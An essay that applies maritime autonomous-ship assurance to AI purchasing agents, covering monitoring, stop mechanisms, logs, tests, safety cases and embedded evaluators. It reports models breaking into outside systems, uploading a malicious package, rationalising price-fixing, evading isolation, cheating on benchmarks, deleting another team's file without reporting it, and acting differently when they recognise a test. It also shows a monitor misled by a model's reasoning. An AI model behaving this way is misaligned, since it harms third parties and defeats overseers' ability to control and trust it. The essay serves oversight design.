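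However, the declared limits don't bound what the agent reads. A coarse grid of the docking controller's inputs had 200 million combinations, but a single twenty-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible word sequences. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but no instrument can show the company which of the sensible ones resemble the model's training data.

An agent can also do harm while staying within its limits. It could split a €9,000 order into two of €4,500 to stay under a limit on order size, though a weekly total would catch this. Price-fixing is harder to catch, because a purchasing agent that helped two approved suppliers agree on their prices would pass every check on suppliers, goods and order size. According to the AI developer Anthropic, its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing during a business test, although it had previously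 described the practice as unethical.

Anthropic gave that example in its September 2026 assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The tests' domain was therefore defined only by a sentence in the prompts, and nothing enforced it.

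Under the MASS Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still in its domain. The models in these tests had plenty of evidence that they were outside theirs. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later showed the same outputs, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The evidence was recognizable, but the model trying to finish the task misread it. The ferry company should therefore use a separate component, such as a firewall or the bank's payment limit, to monitor the boundary.

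### Stopping the agent

When the ferry leaves its Operational Envelope, it holds position in sheltered water. The purchasing agent's fallback state could be to place no new orders and alert a person. Stopping the agent is easier than stopping a ferry because it has no momentum, but stopping doesn't undo orders it has already placed. A supplier may have shipped the goods, and the bank may be unable to recall the payment. If the agent stops ordering on a Friday evening and nobody sees the alert, the ferry could be out of fuel by Monday.

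One of Anthropic's incidents shows why designers should provide a fallback. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's assessment is still preliminary, but a working abort command would have been a simple precaution.

OpenAI has something closer to a fallback for models in training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards from research to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism halts the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If the purchasing agent acted every five seconds, it could take seven more actions in that time, any of which could be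 a payment.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August. The ferry's crew member can see the quay approaching, but with an agent, most of the delay is likely to come from nobody noticing the problem, so the person in charge needs automatic alerts more than a faster switch.

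The requirement for an independent override applies to general-purpose agents almost unchanged. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window relies on the agent to respond, just as a stop button on the docking computer's touchscreen relies on that computer. An independent override would be asking the bank to freeze the agent's account, which works whatever the agent does.

Automatic monitors should be independent too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions, would have reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But its new offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The ferry has the same weakness if its controller and its blocking program share a position fix. A monitor given only the purchasing agent's payments and recipients would avoid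 this weakness, but it would probably raise more false alarms because it would lack the context that makes an unusual order reasonable.

### Trials and updates

A provisional certificate, limited to a stated period and area, would work well for the ferry company. It could try out the agent for two months with ten suppliers, a €500 limit and a person approving each payment. The model's developer is in a different position, because a new model can start work for thousands of customers on the day of its release, whereas a ship trial involves only one ship.

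The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing just before release also comes too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is still using a model internally. An AI equivalent of the provisional certificate would therefore have to cover developers' internal use.

Ships on trial should have extra layers of mitigation, but the models in Anthropic's tests had fewer than usual, because they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have. This standard practice makes sense because the safeguards would hide the abilities that testers want to measure, but it left isolation from the internet as the main protection, and the isolation failed. A ferry crew that disconnected the speed limiter for a test would first add another protection, such as soft fenders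 on the quay. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without these safeguards.

Reviewing a system after changes matters even more for an agent than for the ferry. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly roughly 30% of the time. Although the newer models did better, the size of the change shows that test results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

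The MASS Code's gap on retraining would be wider for general-purpose agents. The purchasing agent's purpose stays the same when its supplier replaces the underlying model, and the ferry company may not hear about the replacement. The company could require the supplier, by contract, to name each version and keep the old one available until the company has repeated its tests. The agent's behaviour can also change without retraining, because it reads notes from earlier work and instructions that employees add. The company could run the same fifty test orders every week and look for differences, since a formal review after every note would be impractical.

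### What the logs can prove

An agent's log is in some ways better evidence than a ferry's, because much of it is readable text. It can include the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a task. Investigators can also rerun the agent from any point in the log with altered evidence, much as they could change one input to the docking network. Anthropic did this with its incidents.

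A single log is weak evidence of how an agent generally behaves. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the model from that transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the first result may have been luck. Unlike replays of the docking network, an agent's reruns can differ, so investigators need many of them to estimate how often a behavior occurs.

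The chain of thought is also an unreliable record of why the agent acted. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. An investigator should give more weight to what the agent read and did than to the reasons it gave.

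The MASS Code's 30 days of storage would be far too short, since the January incident came to light about seven months later. Even when records are kept, a search can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts did with this one. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as severe. The ferry company's task is much easier, because thirty invoices a day come to about 11,000 a year. It could keep every record for years and have a person check a random sample.

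### No conventional ship and no COLREG

An autonomous ship must be as safe as a conventional one. For a purchasing agent, the nearest equivalent to the conventional ship is a human buyer, and the company could give the agent 500 old quotes and compare its choices with the buyer's. The objection that there is nothing to compare an agent with therefore applies mainly to the general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of jobs. Even the comparison with a buyer doesn't show how widely a mistake could spread, because a model that works for 1,000 companies could misread the same standard contract for all of them at once.

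General-purpose agents have no equivalent of the COLREGs. Laws against fraud and price-fixing still apply to purchasing, but no common set of rules lets a supplier's agent predict what the buyer's agent will do next. Testers also have to write their own definitions of bad behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a test or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. In its benchmark, the security startup Gray Swan uses a broader definition that includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. AISI's definition might not count this as cheating if no rule had mentioned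 that file.

Gray Swan launched its public tracker of safety tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows what they would mean for thirty invoices a day if they carried over to purchasing:

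| Model | Runs with cheating | Invoices affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | One every four days |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | About one a day |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Two or three a day |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | About 15 a day |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | About 19 a day |

A ferry company has no good reason to expect exactly the same rates in its own purchasing. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so the scenarios are not a random sample of the company's orders, and an ordinary invoice may offer no shortcut. An average rate of 0.8% could also mean either a little cheating in every scenario, or cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and none in the other 24. If that one scenario resembled purchasing, the best score in the table would be misleading, so the company should ask for results by scenario.

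The comparison between models is more informative. The two Google models differ almost eightfold, so an approval that named only the developer would be of very little use. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour. That is a reason to take even harmless cheating seriously, although it doesn't show how often the ferry company's agent would do something worse.

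### Tests that the agent may recognise

Developers can check a ship simulator against sea trials, but the purchasing agent deals mostly with people, companies and websites, which nobody can simulate accurately. A simulated supplier may answer emails in two seconds, never ask an awkward question and have no history on the web.

An agent may notice such signs and behave differently. Apollo Research calls this *evaluation awareness* and lists it among the limits of testing a model just before release. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. A docking policy can also do worse at sea than in the simulator, but only because its inputs differ, since it has not learned what a test is.

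A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken a test. Suppose that the agent recognises a share *q* of the tests and never fails in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about real work, so after *n* runs without a failure the 95% upper limit on the real failure rate is

3 / [*n*(1 − *q*)]

instead of 3/*n*. With 30,000 clean runs and *q* at 90%, the limit is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the agent recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence at all about its real work. Testers can't easily measure *q*, because a model doesn't always write down what it has noticed.

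Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Optimistically, this means they would have behaved well on the real internet, but Claude Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same statement there. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results generalise, and says that its testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

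The ferry company could avoid some of this by testing the agent during real work. Each month it could mix a few false invoices with the real ones and see whether the agent pays them, much as testers combine a real vessel with simulated traffic. It should do this sparingly and without telling the agent, because an agent that has learned to treat odd invoices as tests might handle a real fraud carelessly.

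Asking an agent whether it behaved well is no substitute for measuring what it did. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's security tests took banned shortcuts, and that when asked afterwards they called this wrong less than half the time. AISI detected the cheating with an automated monitor and treats its results as lower bounds. The US standards institute NIST likewise warns that its own tool for reviewing transcripts may miss some cases. According to The Decoder, AISI also expects that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. By contrast, a better controller doesn't make it harder to measure the ferry's speed when it touches the quay.

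### Safety cases for agents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DNV's assurance case for an AI-enabled system is much the same thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds:

- the system is incapable of causing the harm
- control measures would prevent the harm
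- the system could cause the harm but would not
- credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe

The argument from inability works for the purchasing agent's spending. Suppose the agent's account holds at most €10,000, a person refills it once a week after checking the payments, and every supplier knows that the agent can't buy on credit. The company then can't lose more than €10,000 before the next check, whichever model the agent uses. No comparable limit exists on the harm from price-fixing or from buying life jackets that don't float. To prevent those, the company needs other controls, such as having a person inspect the life jackets. Otherwise it has to argue that the agent wouldn't do such things, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

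OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should write safety cases for training as well as for release, and that companies should have to produce this structured documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. In shipping, the main review comes before a system enters service, and nobody asks the ferry's developers to stop halfway through training. The difference makes sense, because the docking policy can't do anything outside its simulator while it trains. By contrast, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

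OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He expects companies to go ahead without such cases if powerful AI arrives soon.

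Both doubts concern the most capable models in general and are much less of an obstacle for one limited use. The ferry company could write a fairly convincing case today for an agent with a small bank account, but nobody can write one that covers every job the same model might be given. Contracts like DNV's could divide the work, with the developer guaranteeing certain behaviour on stated assumptions and each customer showing that those assumptions hold. In Anthropic's incidents, the tests were acceptable on the assumption that the environment had no internet access, which nobody had verified. A contract between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests could have made somebody responsible for checking it.

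### Evaluators inside the developers

In shipping, someone other than the developer checks the evidence. AI companies started to move in this direction in 2026. In February and March, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed (METR, 2026).

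In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms of three of these arrangements are fairly clear from public accounts:

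| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
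| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories, but no veto | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

The details about METR come from Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, which reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI declined, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

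Apollo Research's assignment looks a lot like an assurance case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The Mythos 5 incident involved no attempt to evade oversight, but it is relevant to the last claim because it shows that a monitor can read a model's reasoning and reach the wrong conclusion.

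Critics say assessors' access to OpenAI is too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but says the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

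The broader access at Anthropic has critics too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR disclosed the ties itself, but the point about authority is more serious. A ship can hardly trade if a classification society refuses to class it, whereas METR can publish an unfavourable report but can't keep a model out of service.

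Publication has some value of its own. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody outside could have corrected that impression from the public report alone.

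Evaluators' fees raise the same concern here as in shipping. Stanciuc (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and says that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Access and independence also don't replace a good test method. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face makes this point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) by calling for expertise and repeatable tests. Secret tests are hard for others to repeat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also stops other laboratories from checking its results.

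### What a law could add

Current AI assurance resembles ship classification without a flag state, since independent bodies examine the evidence but no government has to approve the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would change this for companies that build the most capable models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI also wants governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

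The power to block training would be the biggest change, because someone other than the developer could refuse a training run. It would also create the capacity problem seen in shipping, because a government deciding on a training run would probably depend on a few organisations such as METR, much as many flag states depend on classification societies. The MASS Code has no close equivalent to the waiting period, since it does not limit how soon a ship's developers may start on the next design.

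The proposed law applies to model developers, whereas maritime approval applies to a particular ship in a particular service. The ferry company would need an Administration's approval for its docking controller, but this law would not require it to get approval for its purchasing agent. The company might still have to convince its insurer. Like the marine insurers who first wanted ships classed, an insurer that covers losses caused by agents would have good reason to ask about payment limits, logs and the exact model version.
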